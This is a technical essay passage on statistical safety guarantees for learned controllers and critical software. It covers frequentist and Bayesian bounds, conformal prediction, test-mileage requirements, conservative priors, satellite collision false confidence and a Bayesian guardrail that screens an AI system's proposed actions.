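If the drones were good, every bound in the pile would have been correct. So to judge a clean record, the regulator would like to know how common bad drones are, which is the kind of information a prior contains. The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this objection in 1934, when he wondered whether Neyman's confidence was a "confidence trick". Morey and colleagues think the criticism was accurate but missed Neyman's purpose, which was to control how often people make errors.

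### The same form in learning, control and prediction

Guarantees for learned systems often take the form of Lavaei's formula, with one probability for failures in operation and another for unlucky data. These guarantees differ in which data vary at random.

In learning theory, the probability comes from the random draw of the training set. Leslie Valiant introduced the standard framework, later called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in 1984. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, the learned function is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

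A training algorithm looks at the data before it chooses a function, so it may choose one that fits by luck. Suppose it can choose among N functions and finds one that makes no error on the n examples. The probability that any function with an error rate above ε would fit them all is at most N(1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives

ε ≈ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With a single function and δ at 5%, this bound is the rule of three. For a network the size of Eschmann and colleagues' quadrotor controller, which has 2,084 32-bit parameters, ln N is about 46,000. A bound of 3 in 10,000 would then require 154 million training examples without an error. Delseny and colleagues list three sources of error in a learned function: the best function available may still be wrong, a worse one may look better on the training sample, and the algorithm may fail to find the function that does best on that sample.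 The randomness in a PAC bound comes from the draw of the training sample.

The control engineers Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved a similar result in 2008 for what they call the scenario approach. An engineer draws N scenarios at random, for example N histories of gusts, and computes the best design that stays within its limits in all of them. If the problem is convex (roughly, any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable) and the design has d adjustable parameters, then the probability that it breaks its limits in more than a share ε of new scenarios is at most

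Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

Here the probability is over the scenarios used in the design. With one parameter, the sum is (1 − ε)ᴺ, as in the drone calculation. With ten parameters and 10,000 scenarios, the 95% bound rises from 3 to about 16 in 10,000, because the engineer has more ways to tune the design to the particular gusts in the sample. The theorem doesn't cover training a neural network, because that is not a convex problem.

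Conformal prediction puts error margins on the forecasts of any model, however it works. Suppose a network predicts where the drone will be in one second. The developer measures its errors on 999 calibration flights and finds that the 900th smallest is 40 cm. If those flights and the next one are exchangeable, the drone's position on the next flight will be within 40 cm of the forecast with probability at least 90%. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are sorted, and in any of the first 900 it is at most 40 cm.

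This 90% is a probability over the random draw of both the calibration flights and the new flight. Once the developer has settled on 40 cm, the true share of future flights within that margin is a fixed number near 90%. For 95% of possible calibration sets, the resulting margin covers at least 88% of future flights.

Even then, the share is an average over all kinds of flights. If one flight in ten is windy, a margin that holds for 99% of calm flights and only 9% of windy ones still has 90% coverage. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, make this point about proteins designed with machine learning. They write that coverage can't be guaranteed for each particular protein without strong assumptions about how sequences determine properties. They suggest using conformal methods to choose between design algorithms, and doubt that the methods suit decisions about single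 proteins.

### A conformal guarantee for controllers

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, February 2026) turned such error margins into a guarantee for whole trajectories. A neural network learns from recorded trajectories how the system moves, then predicts where the controller will take it from a given starting state over the next K steps. Conformal prediction uses 1,000 calibration trajectories to put a region around each predicted state, so that the real system should stay inside the regions for the entire trajectory with probability 90%. The starting state passes the safety check if no region touches an unsafe state.

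Ma and colleagues ran this check on 2,000 new starting states. Their lower bound on the probability of a safe trajectory is

(share that passed − √(ln(2/δ)/2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where N is 2,000, α is the 10% allowed for prediction errors and δ is 5%. The square root is a margin of 0.03 for having checked only a sample. They also trained the controllers to do well on the check, starting with short trajectories and lengthening them as training went on.

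The new method was compared with five others on seven simulated tasks. In one, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The other methods gave no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second), while the new one still certified safety with high probability at 50 steps (2.5 seconds). Two of the other methods did about as well in the main quadrotor tasks, but only because their quadrotors had learned to stay roughly in place. The new method's controllers rarely broke a limit in runs far longer than the certified ones.

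The formula's "high probability" is at most 83% (0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95), even if all 2,000 starting states pass. Shrinking the sampling margin to 1 in 10,000 would take 184 million starting states. The rule of three would need only about 30,000, provided they all passed, because it relies on failures being rare.

The theorem behind the formula also requires the 90% to hold for every fixed starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. Average coverage is enough if one adds the probabilities of the two ways to fail, an unverified start and a trajectory that leaves its regions, instead of multiplying the probabilities of success. This change lowers the best possible result by only about 0.3 percentage points. The guarantee would also be clearer if it left out the last factor and reported two numbers: with 95% confidence, at least 87% of trajectories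 are safe.

### How much testing a small number takes

By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs without a failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) worked out what this means for software that controls aircraft or reactors. It considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this requirement fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Observing one failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

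Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extend the trend. For one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

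The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two or more fail together only about 3 times in 10¹² runs. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also cannot establish independence at the low failure rates that matter. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions were independent would think the system several hundred times safer than it is.

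Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. A program that handles one input a day in service, but ten a second on the test bench, needs about 1.3 years of testing. For most real-time software, Butler and Finelli saw only two options, to accept a weaker requirement or to give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability levels people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". The international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of safety software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

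Cars have an easier target, since human drivers set the benchmark. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they meet it, based on the US rates per 100 million miles in 2013.

| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
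| To estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three. The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of succeeding if the cars really are 20% safer. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. That fleet would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

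A larger fleet would finish the test sooner. Ten thousand such cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but all of them would be on the road before anyone had demonstrated their safety. The number of miles required depends on the chosen confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

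### Which flights belong together

A single run belongs to many classes, and each class can have its own failure rate. Suppose 1,000 of the drone's 10,000 clean flights took place in strong wind, and 100 of those windy flights were at night. The 95% bound is 3 in 10,000 for all flights, 3 in 1,000 for windy flights and 3 in 100 for windy night flights. All three bounds are valid, so someone who wants to know the risk of flying tonight in strong wind has to choose between them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

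Choosing a benchmark raises the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock include motorcycle deaths, which occur at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Leaving them out would make human drivers look safer, so autonomous cars would have to drive further to show that they meet the benchmark.

A frequentist guarantee applies to a particular class of flights, so the developer should name the class before the test and draw the test flights from it. If several classes matter, the developer can give a bound for each and loosen the bounds to allow for the extra chances of error. With ten classes, replacing 3/n by 5.3/n keeps all ten bounds correct together at least 95% of the time. Each statement is then precise, but the people under tonight's flight path still don't know which bound to use, because the narrowest class fits their case best but has the least data.

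### An accident that cannot be repeated

A confidence level understood as a long-run frequency can still apply to an accident that can happen only once, because Neyman's theory does not need the same problem to recur. He imagines a statistician who deals with a thousand different problems, each with its own unknown quantity and its own kind of data. If every method has a 99% chance of giving a correct statement, about 99% of the statements will be correct. An inspector who certifies a dam, a drone and a reactor is in the same position, because the inspector repeats the work of certifying even though each system is different.

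This is a good answer for the inspector. It is less comforting for people who live beside one of the dams for which the statement was wrong, and if one mistake could kill everyone, later successes would not make up for it. The obvious remedy is a higher confidence level, which requires surprisingly little extra testing. Reducing the method's error rate from 5% to one in a million replaces 3/n by 13.8/n, so the same bound takes fewer than five times as many clean flights. Establishing a very low failure rate takes far more testing. A regulator who wants a bound of one in a billion per run needs billions of runs at any usual confidence level, and for some catastrophes nobody can safely carry out even one realistic test.

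### Valid bounds that are absurd

Suppose the developer skips the flights and rolls a 20-sided die. On a 20, the developer declares that the drone never crashes, and on any other roll that its failure rate is at most 100%. The second statement is always true, so this procedure is right at least 95% of the time for every possible drone. It therefore gives a valid 95% bound by Neyman's definition, even though the developer will declare about one drone in 20 crash-free without flying it.

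Among valid methods, frequentists prefer those that rule out false values most often, a property called power, and this second requirement excludes the die. If the drone crashes on one flight in 100, the die gives a bound below that rate only 5% of the time, but the roll provides no information about the drone. If the drone rarely crashes, flight tests regularly give a useful bound, while the die almost never does.

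More sensible methods can also go wrong for particular data. Morey and colleagues discuss a lost submarine, 10 metres long, with a hatch at its midpoint. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. The stretch between the bubbles contains the hatch half the time, so it is a valid 50% interval. But if the bubbles are 8 metres apart, the hatch must lie between them, and if they are a centimetre apart, it almost certainly doesn't. The interval is therefore narrowest when it is least likely to contain the hatch. *Statistics Wars and Submarines* (2018) presents the example as an argument used in a statistical dispute that has gone unresolved for over 80 years.

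The submarine example is a reason to choose a better interval. Psychonomic Society's *When you could be sure that the submarine is yellow* describes a Bayesian interval that is narrow when the bubbles are far apart and wide when they are close. It contains the hatch in exactly half of repeated samples, so frequentists can use it too, but the definition of confidence gives no reason to choose it. Neyman (1977) quotes a critic's complaint about "the impossibility of utilizing all the information", though he thought the critic had sometimes misrepresented him. This objection doesn't apply to the drone's bound if the flights are independent and share one failure rate, because the number of crashes then contains all the information in the record about that rate.

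### Stopping when the record looks good

The developer wants a bound of 3 in 10,000, but the drone crashes on flight 6,000. With one crash in n flights, the bound is 4.7/n, so the developer could still reach the target by continuing to about 15,800 flights. With two crashes it would take 21,000 flights, and with three about 25,800. Each calculation, taken alone, is wrong at most 5% of the time. But a developer willing to continue through three crashes has four chances to pass, and a drone with a true crash rate just above 3 in 10,000 will pass about 11% of the time.

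Retraining makes this worse. If the developer retrains the network after every crash and starts counting again, and ten successive versions all have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one will complete 10,000 flights without a crash.

Neyman's method rules out such practices because the developer has to choose the experiment and the formula before seeing the data. A developer who wants the option of continuing the test can divide the 5% in advance among the four chances to pass. The first chance then comes after 14,600 clean flights instead of 10,000.

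A frequentist bound depends on the test plan. Two developers with identical records of 10,000 clean flights can be entitled to different bounds because one of them would have continued testing after a crash. Some critics find this strange, and in a Bayesian calculation the plan makes no difference. But a regulator who lets developers keep testing until they pass will license more bad drones than one who doesn't, and the frequentist bound accounts for that. The regulator therefore needs to see the test plan, including any abandoned versions, as well as the results.

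### Deployment unlike the test

Neyman makes his long-run claim only for data that follow the probability law the statistician assumed. For the drone, part of that assumption is that the mix of flying conditions stays the same.

If the mix of conditions changes in a known way, the developer can adjust the bound. Suppose a tenth of the test flights were windy, but half of the flights in service will be. Windy flights are five times as common in service as in the test, and calm ones are less common, so the failure rate in service is at most five times the rate in the test mix. The bound rises from 3 to 15 in 10,000. If service includes icy conditions that never occurred in the test, the multiplier is infinite and the test flights provide no bound.

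Fannjiang and Listgarten describe conformal methods that make similar corrections. Protein designers look for properties that no known protein has, so they deliberately use algorithms that search outside the region the training data came from. The corrected intervals widen as the designs move away from that data. They also depend on how much more common each kind of protein is among the designs than in the data, and estimates of that ratio become unreliable when the two groups differ a lot.

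In Ma and colleagues' two-dimensional quadrotor task, the drone always starts level and motionless in a box half a metre wide, so the guarantee doesn't cover a drone that starts elsewhere or is already moving. A developer can widen the box and run the check again. Correcting for a system that behaves differently under test is harder, because even a perfect match of starting states and weather would not make the test flights representative.

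## Bayesian guarantees and where the belief comes from

A frequentist bound does not give the probability that this particular drone is safe. Calculating that probability with Bayes' theorem requires specifying how probable each failure rate was before the drone flew.

With a flat prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior after n clean flights is

p(θ | D) = (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ.

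The posterior distribution of θ has an average of 1/(n + 2), and the posterior probability that θ is above b is (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹. For 10,000 flights, these formulas give the developer's predictive probability of 1 in 10,000 and credible bound of 3 in 10,000. The frequentist bound comes from (1 − b)ⁿ instead, so the flat prior has the same effect on the bound as one extra clean flight. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) finds the same agreement for autonomous cars. Both methods require about 275 million miles without a death to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers, and their answers differ by one mile.

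However, the flat prior is an odd belief. It assigns a 50% probability to the drone crashing on more than half its flights, and nobody who believed that would launch it. A developer who has spent two years on the controller will want to use a more favourable prior.

### A 90% belief that the controller is perfect

Another developer might be 90% sure, before any flight, that the controller never crashes, and spread the remaining 10% evenly over failure rates from 0 to 1. That developer would reach a very different answer from the same 10,000 flights.

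- A perfect controller is certain to produce a clean record, so this possibility contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- For an imperfect controller, the average of (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ over the even spread is 1/10,001, so this possibility contributes 0.1/10,001, or about 0.00001.

The posterior probability that the controller is imperfect is 0.00001/0.90001, or about 1 in 90,000. If it is imperfect, the next flight crashes with probability 1 in 10,002, as before. Multiplying the two gives

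1/90,000 × 1/10,002 ≈ 1.1 in a billion.

This is 90,000 times lower than the figure from the flat prior, and the drone has not flown a single extra flight.

The even spread of the other 10% matters as much to this result as the 90% does. It amounts to a belief that an imperfect controller is probably terrible, because nine-tenths of the spread lies on failure rates above 1 in 10. Ten thousand flights easily rule out a terrible controller. They can't rule out one that crashes once in 20,000 flights, but the developer had given a prior probability of only 1 in 100,000 to an imperfect controller with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

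A colleague might agree about the 90% but expect any remaining defect to be subtle, since simulation would have exposed an obvious one. If the colleague puts the whole 10% on a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the clean record leaves a 3.9% probability of a defect. The probability that the next flight crashes is then 3.9 in a million, about 3,500 times the first developer's figure. The record can't settle the disagreement, because the first developer gave it a probability of 90% in advance and the colleague 94%. A claim as small as one in a billion therefore depends mostly on the prior.

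### What failure-free operation can support

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much of the work the test can do. They considered software that runs continuously and fails at an unknown rate per hour. With a prior from a standard family called the gamma distributions, the probability that a program will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

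((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

The prior counts roughly as a failures in b hours of earlier operation. For an observer with no useful prior beliefs, Littlewood and Strigini reduce the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run without failing then has even odds of running for as long again without failing. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion failure-free hours, which takes about 114,000 years.

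A strong prior avoids a long test, but the test then contributes little to the result. Suppose the requirement is even odds of running a million hours without failure, and the developer can test for only 1,000 hours. With a set to 1, the observer must start with even odds of 999,000 hours, and a failure-free test adds only the last 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that Bayesian and classical answers generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the Bayesian starts with extremely strong beliefs, and that such beliefs need a scientific foundation.

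Littlewood and Strigini looked for such a foundation in several places, including the record of the development method. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 90% belief that a new controller is perfect would therefore need eight earlier controllers built the same way, all of them perfect. Somebody would also have to know that each of the eight was perfect, which is the same problem as knowing it for the new one. And the new controller would have to resemble the old ones in whatever matters for safety, though Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

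A mathematical proof could support a stronger belief, but proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. If a proof is wrong, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. A good development record combined with a long failure-free test raises confidence, but in their view not dramatically.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stand by their main argument but would give more weight to the probability that software is perfect. Good practice and proofs aim to remove faults altogether, so they are evidence that a program has none, but little evidence of whether its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. On this view, it is sensible for a prior to put some probability on a failure rate of exactly zero. But nobody collects the statistics that would justify a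 particular amount, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They also complain that other people credit them with fixed numerical limits on what anyone can demonstrate. They set none, and think the limits depend on the system and the available evidence. For instance, faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, although the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator is right.

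It is harder to believe that a learned controller is perfect than that a few lines of shutdown code are. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a separate safety monitor, such as a simple program that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They also replace "never fails" with a very low failure rate, because even a car with flawless software can burst a tyre.

### The worst prior that fits

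If developers can't justify a whole prior, they can state the few beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues set out this approach in 2011, and others, including Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao, have extended it under the name conservative Bayesian inference. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes it, the assessor considers all priors that satisfy the stated beliefs and reports the most conservative result.

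Let the only stated belief be that the drone's controller is perfect with probability 90%. The other 10% may sit on any failure rate q, and the probability of a crash on the next flight is then

0.1 q(1 − q)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ).

The defect hardly matters if q is tiny, and the clean flights have already ruled it out if q is large. The worst value of q is in between, at about 1.04/n, or 1 in 9,600 for 10,000 flights, where the formula gives 3.9 in a million. The colleague who expected a subtle defect therefore had almost exactly the worst prior. Spreading the 10% over several rates can't produce a higher figure.

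After n clean flights, the worst case is about 0.039/n. Getting it down to one in a billion takes 39 million clean flights with the 90% belief, compared with a billion under the flat prior. The belief also lets the developer be at least 95% sure that the failure rate θ is no higher than 0.75/n, a quarter of the frequentist bound of 3/n.

The difference between an even spread and the worst case grows with the number of future flights the guarantee covers. For the next 100,000 flights, the probability of at least one crash is 1 in 100,000 under the even spread and 7.3% in the worst case. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the general formula in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. In its limit, where the drone flies forever, the guaranteed probability of never crashing stays at 90% however many flights the drone has already completed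 without a crash, because a defect can always be too rare for those flights to reveal.

A single crash voids the guarantee. It shows that the controller is not perfect, and since the assessor said nothing about how bad an imperfect controller might be, the worst case is one that crashes on almost every flight. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result is not too conservative, because it reflects how little the assessor was willing to claim. For a guarantee to hold after a crash, the assessor must also assign a probability to some middle range of failure rates, for example 0.9% to rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A single upper limit, such as a 99% belief that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, is not enough, because all of that 99% could be on rates so close to zero that a crash would practically rule them out.

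Salako and Muhammad also test how much the result from a flat prior depends on the prior's exact shape. An assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 clean runs to be 99% sure that the next 46 will be clean. They then keep only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst-case distribution of belief within each range. The number of runs needed rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end, so an assessor who chose the flat prior because it seemed cautious would have done only about a tenth of the required testing. All these figures assume independent runs, and they cite earlier results in which small departures from independence made a significant difference.

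Conservative inference can require more testing than a frequentist method, or less. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous car is as safe as a human driver, Zhao and colleagues require 69 million miles without a death if the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer. If the assessor is only 10% sure, they require 476 million. The lower mileage depends on a strong belief that somebody must have justified before the car reached the road. No amount of driving without a death supports a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor stated no belief about death rates that low.

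No single prior is the worst for every purpose. For the claim that the drone's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the worst prior puts the 10% just above 1 in 1,000. Reusing that prior to predict the next flight would give a failure probability of 5 in a billion, nearly 800 times lower than the true worst case. Zhao and colleagues warn that such reuse always gives an optimistic result.

They also consider what happens when a company replaces the tested version of a car with a new one, as it does whenever it retrains the network. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim about human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% sure, another 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version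 needed, because the assessor had a direct 90% belief in the old version's safety but trusts the new one only by comparison.

### When the prior stops mattering

If the drone crashes on its 10,001st flight, the developer who was 90% sure of a perfect controller has to give up that belief and is left with only the even spread. Their probability of a crash on the next flight rises from 1.1 in a billion to 2 in 10,000, a factor of 180,000. From then on, this developer agrees exactly with the one who started from a flat prior.

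With more crashes, the choice of prior makes little difference to the bound. After 100 crashes in a million flights, a flat prior gives a 95% bound of 1.18 in 10,000. A prior that favours low rates, with a density proportional to 1/θ, gives 1.17 in 10,000, and the frequentist bound is 1.18 in 10,000. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why. The theorem assumes that the number of parameters is fixed, that the true value is not at the edge of its range, that the prior gives some weight to the values around it, and that some smoothness conditions hold. As the sample size n grows, the posterior then approaches a bell curve centred on the value that fits the data best, whatever the prior was. The curve's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and a 95% credible bound becomes correct in about 95% of repeated samples.

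A safety case seldom meets these conditions. When a system has had no failures, the best-fitting failure rate is zero, which is at the edge of the possible range, so the posterior is not bell-shaped. The theorem becomes useful only after dozens of crashes, and a system with that record is unlikely to be considered for a licence.

In a neural network, exchanging two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so no amount of data can single out one setting of the parameters. Models with infinitely many parameters can fail more seriously. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman studied repeated measurements of a quantity where the distribution of the errors is unknown and both the quantity and the distribution are given a reasonable-looking prior. They proved that for some error distributions the posterior concentrates around wrong values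 of the quantity, however many measurements are made. Two people with different priors could then both become more certain without ever agreeing.

Dennis Cox found a milder failure in 1993 in fitting a smooth curve through noisy points. His Bayesian regions usually contained the true curve more often than their stated probability. But for almost every curve the prior could generate, coverage fell close to zero at some sample sizes, including arbitrarily large ones.

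### Gaussian-process controllers

Curve fitting matters for safety because many learned controllers depend on it. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, and engineers use it to learn how a machine moves from recordings of its motion. The prior takes the form of a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs should be related. After training, the model gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each input x, and σ(x) grows with distance from the data. A safety argument then needs a multiplier β for which the true function f satisfies

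|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) at every relevant x.

Niranjan Srinivas, Andreas Krause and colleagues proved both a Bayesian and a frequentist bound of this form in 2010. In the Bayesian version, f is a random draw from the prior. For 1,000 inputs, one set of data and a 5% probability of error, β is √(2 ln(1000/0.05)), or about 4.5.

In the frequentist version, f is fixed and only the measurement noise is random. The engineer has to supply an upper bound B on the function's norm, which measures its size and roughness as the kernel defines them. Without noise, β equals B. With noise, the 2010 formula is so loose that it is almost useless in practice. Christian Fiedler, Carsten Scherer and Sebastian Trimpe reported in 2021 that practitioners often replaced such formulas with rules of thumb, which voids the guarantee. They derived tighter bounds that engineers can compute directly, and showed that these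 bounds weaken only gradually if the kernel is somewhat wrong.

The engineer still has to know B, and Fiedler and other colleagues later argued that engineering knowledge rarely provides it. If an engineer sets B to 2 and the true norm is 10, the noise-free guarantee is five times too narrow, and the data may not reveal the error. So the frequentist bound has no prior, but it relies on an assumption that is about as hard to defend. The two versions also apply to different functions. With the usual kernels, a function drawn at random from a Gaussian process has an infinite norm with probability 1, so no value of B would be large enough.

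*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) bases a guarantee for learned controllers on a Gaussian process. Before each action, a program called a shield predicts what would happen if the learned controller acted once and a simple backup controller then took over. The shield allows the action if the predicted path, with a margin for error, stays safe and ends in a region where the backup can keep the machine indefinitely. Otherwise the backup acts at once. The risks of the steps add up, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 per step over 1,000 steps guarantees a safe run with probability at least 90%.

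In most of the tests, Goodall used a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 per step, which extends the margin to 4.3 standard deviations. Showing that the risk is this low from sampled runs alone, at 99% confidence, would take about 460,000 runs for every decision. The shield needs no sampled runs because it assumes the bell curve is accurate that far from its centre.

By the end of training, the shielded controllers broke no limits in any of ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. They broke some early on, while the model's error estimates were still poor. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the model is well calibrated with probability at least 1 − δ. The meaning of δ depends on whether a Bayesian or a frequentist bound justifies that assumption. In the most complex task, a hopping robot, the shield overrode the learned controller at every step, so the backup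 controller kept the robot from ever falling.

### Worse tracking, lower risk

The most serious objection to Bayesian guarantees comes from satellite operators' calculations of collision risk. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) examines a puzzle that analysts already knew about, which is that poorer tracking data can make a collision look less likely.

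Suppose two satellites will collide if their centres pass within 10 metres of each other. Tracking gives an estimate of where one will pass relative to the other, with a standard error of σ in each of two directions. If every position was equally likely before tracking, belief about the true position follows a bell-shaped distribution centred on the estimate. The collision probability is the share of that distribution that lies within 10 metres of the other satellite.

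| Tracking error σ | Collision probability if the estimated miss is 100 m | Highest probability that any estimate could give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 1 in 1 million | 12% |
| 70 m | 1 in 270 | 1% |
| 200 m | 1 in 900 | 1 in 800 |
| 1 km | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The rise between 20 and 70 metres makes sense, because a less certain miss could more easily be a hit. After that the probability falls, because the same total belief is spread over a larger area while the circle stays the same size. Operators commonly consider a manoeuvre when the probability reaches about 1 in 10,000. With a tracking error of 1 km, no estimate can reach that figure, because an analyst would be at least 99.995% sure that there will be no collision even if the satellites were heading straight for each other.

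Balch, Martin and Ferson prove that this can happen with any posterior that has a continuous density. Whatever the true parameter value is, some false statement will receive at least 99% belief in at least 99% of repeated samples, and the same holds for any other level of belief and frequency below 100%. One such statement is that the parameter lies outside a very small region around its true value. This is false, but the posterior puts so little probability on the region that the statement nearly always receives a high level of belief.

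The theorem does not cover a prior that gives positive probability to a crash rate of exactly zero, but such a prior can mislead in much the same way. Suppose the drone actually crashes once in 100,000 flights. Then 90% of test campaigns will have no crashes, and after each of these the developer with the 90% prior will be 99.999% sure that the drone never crashes.

Balch, Martin and Ferson recommend that operators draw a region around the estimated position, using a method whose regions contain the true position in, say, 95% of repeated samples, and manoeuvre if the region includes a collision. Operators would then miss at most 5% of real collision courses, however bad the tracking. But with a tracking error of 1 km, they would have to manoeuvre for every estimated miss of less than about 2.5 km. If all true positions are equally common, they would make about 64,000 manoeuvres for each collision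 avoided.

A Bayesian defence of the low number is based on this drawback. If the prior matches the actual traffic, only 1 in 20,000 encounters with such poor tracking and an estimated miss of 100 metres ends in a collision. The theorem describes what happens when the satellites are on a collision course, but the operator doesn't know whether they are, and most are not. This defence is good if the prior is right, but an analyst with some reason to fear a collision course should use a different prior. Giving a collision course a prior probability of 1% and spreading the rest evenly over a circle of 5 km radius raises the probability of collision from 1 in 20,000 to 11%.

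The theorem also doesn't show whether the false statement matters to anyone. For the drone, the false statement might be that the failure rate lies outside a tiny interval around 5 in 10,000, which no regulator would ask about. Regulators want upper bounds, and a bound based on the flat prior is too low in at most about 5% of campaigns, because it is nearly identical to the frequentist bound. Trouble is more likely when the harmful outcome occupies a small part of a large space of possibilities, as a collision does.

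Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Tore Schweder replied to the paper in 2020 with a frequentist method that works with the distance between the satellites instead of their positions. It avoids false confidence, but for a tracking error of 1 km and an estimated miss of 100 metres, it assigns 99.5% confidence to a distance of 10 metres or less. That figure shows that the data can't rule out a collision, but it isn't the probability of one.

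A Bayesian operator would in any case look at more than the collision probability before deciding. The 1 in 20,000 is not resilient in Lewis's sense, because one good radar pass could move it close to zero or up to 39%, the most that a tracking error of 10 metres allows. If the encounter is still a day away, the operator should pay for the radar pass.

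## Bounds on harm when the true model is unknown

A satellite operator can often get a better measurement before deciding, but a system that acts many times a day usually has to choose while several models of its surroundings still fit the data. Some of those models may predict that the next action is dangerous while others predict that it is safe.

Suppose the drone's developer starts with ten equally probable theories, which put the failure rate at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 in 10,000. After 10,000 flights without a failure, the developer can turn the theories into one number in several ways.

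| What the developer does with the ten theories | Resulting failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Averages them, weighted by posterior probability | 1.6 in 10,000 |
| Takes the worst theory on the list | 10 in 10,000 |
| Discards the theories that the flights have made implausible, and takes the worst of the rest | 5 in 10,000 |

If the true rate is 5 in 10,000, averaging the theories gives a figure only a third as high. The worst theory on the list gives 10 in 10,000, which is a safe bound as long as the list includes the true theory, but another million clean flights would not lower it. Discarding theories lets the developer learn from the flights, and the resulting bound can be trusted if the rule for discarding rarely removes the true theory.

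### The most worried member of the committee

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop such a rule for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks those too likely to cause harm.

Suppose several models fit the data equally well and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts can underestimate the risk. For example, if nine models assign an action no probability of harm and the tenth assigns it 50%, the average is 5%, which is ten times too low if the tenth model is correct. Using the highest forecast instead ensures that the estimate is never below the true probability. But a large set of models will nearly always include one that predicts harm from every action, so only models that are plausible enough given the data should count.

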